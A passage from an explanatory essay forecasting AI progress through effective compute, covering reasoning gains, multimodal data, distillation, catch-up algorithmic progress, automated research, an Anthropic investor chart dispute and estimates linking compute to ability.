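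Looping a model's layers doesn't raise effective compute, since an ordinary model trained with the same computation has a lower loss. Looping does save memory, but effective compute doesn't measure that. Longer written reasoning has had a much larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in effective compute on tests such as GPQA, equal to about ten months of progress at the old rate, though the longer reasoning requires extra computation for every answer. Developers would have to keep finding gains of that size to change the growth rate.

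Images and video would mainly help compute keep growing. If a developer enlarges the model and its data by the same factor, three times the data supports a training run with nine times the compute. That postpones a data shortage by 16 months if compute grows fivefold a year, and by more than five years if it grows 1.5-fold a year, so data matters less if chips or money run short first. These estimates assume that the new tokens are as useful as text, but they don't appear to be for learning language. Effective compute also doesn't measure the skills a robot could learn from video.

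Progress in small local models depends on how quickly developers can reproduce existing abilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this by tracking which models reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The author expects a further reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with a range of 2- to 200-fold. At a 20-fold annual reduction, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations today would need 10^23 a little over two years from now. At a threefold annual reduction, reaching that level would take more than six years.

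Distillation explains some of this speed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute, but it needed a teacher that was already trained. Small models can therefore catch up quickly without advancing the frontier, and might slow its progress by making large training runs less profitable.

Automated research could change the growth rate for much longer. Suppose it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that each year brought two years of gains and efficiency grew ninefold a year instead of threefold. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold, and five years of progress would take 5.2 years, almost cancelling the slowdown in compute. If compute kept growing fivefold, the same progress would take 3.6 years. But extra AI researchers would contribute much less if experiments are the main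 constraint, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

Anthropic has encouraged investors to expect such a change. A slide from its share offering, described in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026), shows its efficiency at pretraining on code rising faster than exponentially from July 2024 to October 2026. The vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab, a researcher at MIT, said this left the chart without any content, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote ordinary legal wording. Anthropic also advertises a more than fourfold gain in "compute efficiency" in the offering, but this measures revenue per unit of compute, not training efficiency.

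In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers said what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. They evidently find the agents very useful, but people's impressions of such tools have been badly wrong before.

### From effective compute to ability

Even a correct forecast of effective compute would leave much uncertain about what AI could do. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 0.39 units, roughly two thirds of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By their conversion to METR's measure, that makes the time horizon 4.2 times as long, while Whitfill and colleagues' results imply 2.8 times. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year for five years, the horizon becomes 4,400 times as long by the first estimate and 470 times by the second.

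Ho and colleagues also estimate how fast ability would rise if training compute stopped growing. Their central estimate is 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. At that slower rate, five years of progress at the frontier's pace would take about nine years. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so it could take anywhere from five and a half to 27 years.

Reinforcement learning fits the model worst. Laboratories publish too little about their post-training compute, so most efficiency estimates largely omit it. Anthropic once informally put the gain from post-training at threefold a year, without giving reasons. Gains from reinforcement learning may also not be steady, because they can level off until developers supply a stronger base model or new tasks. Effective compute also excludes any extra computation a model uses to answer a question.
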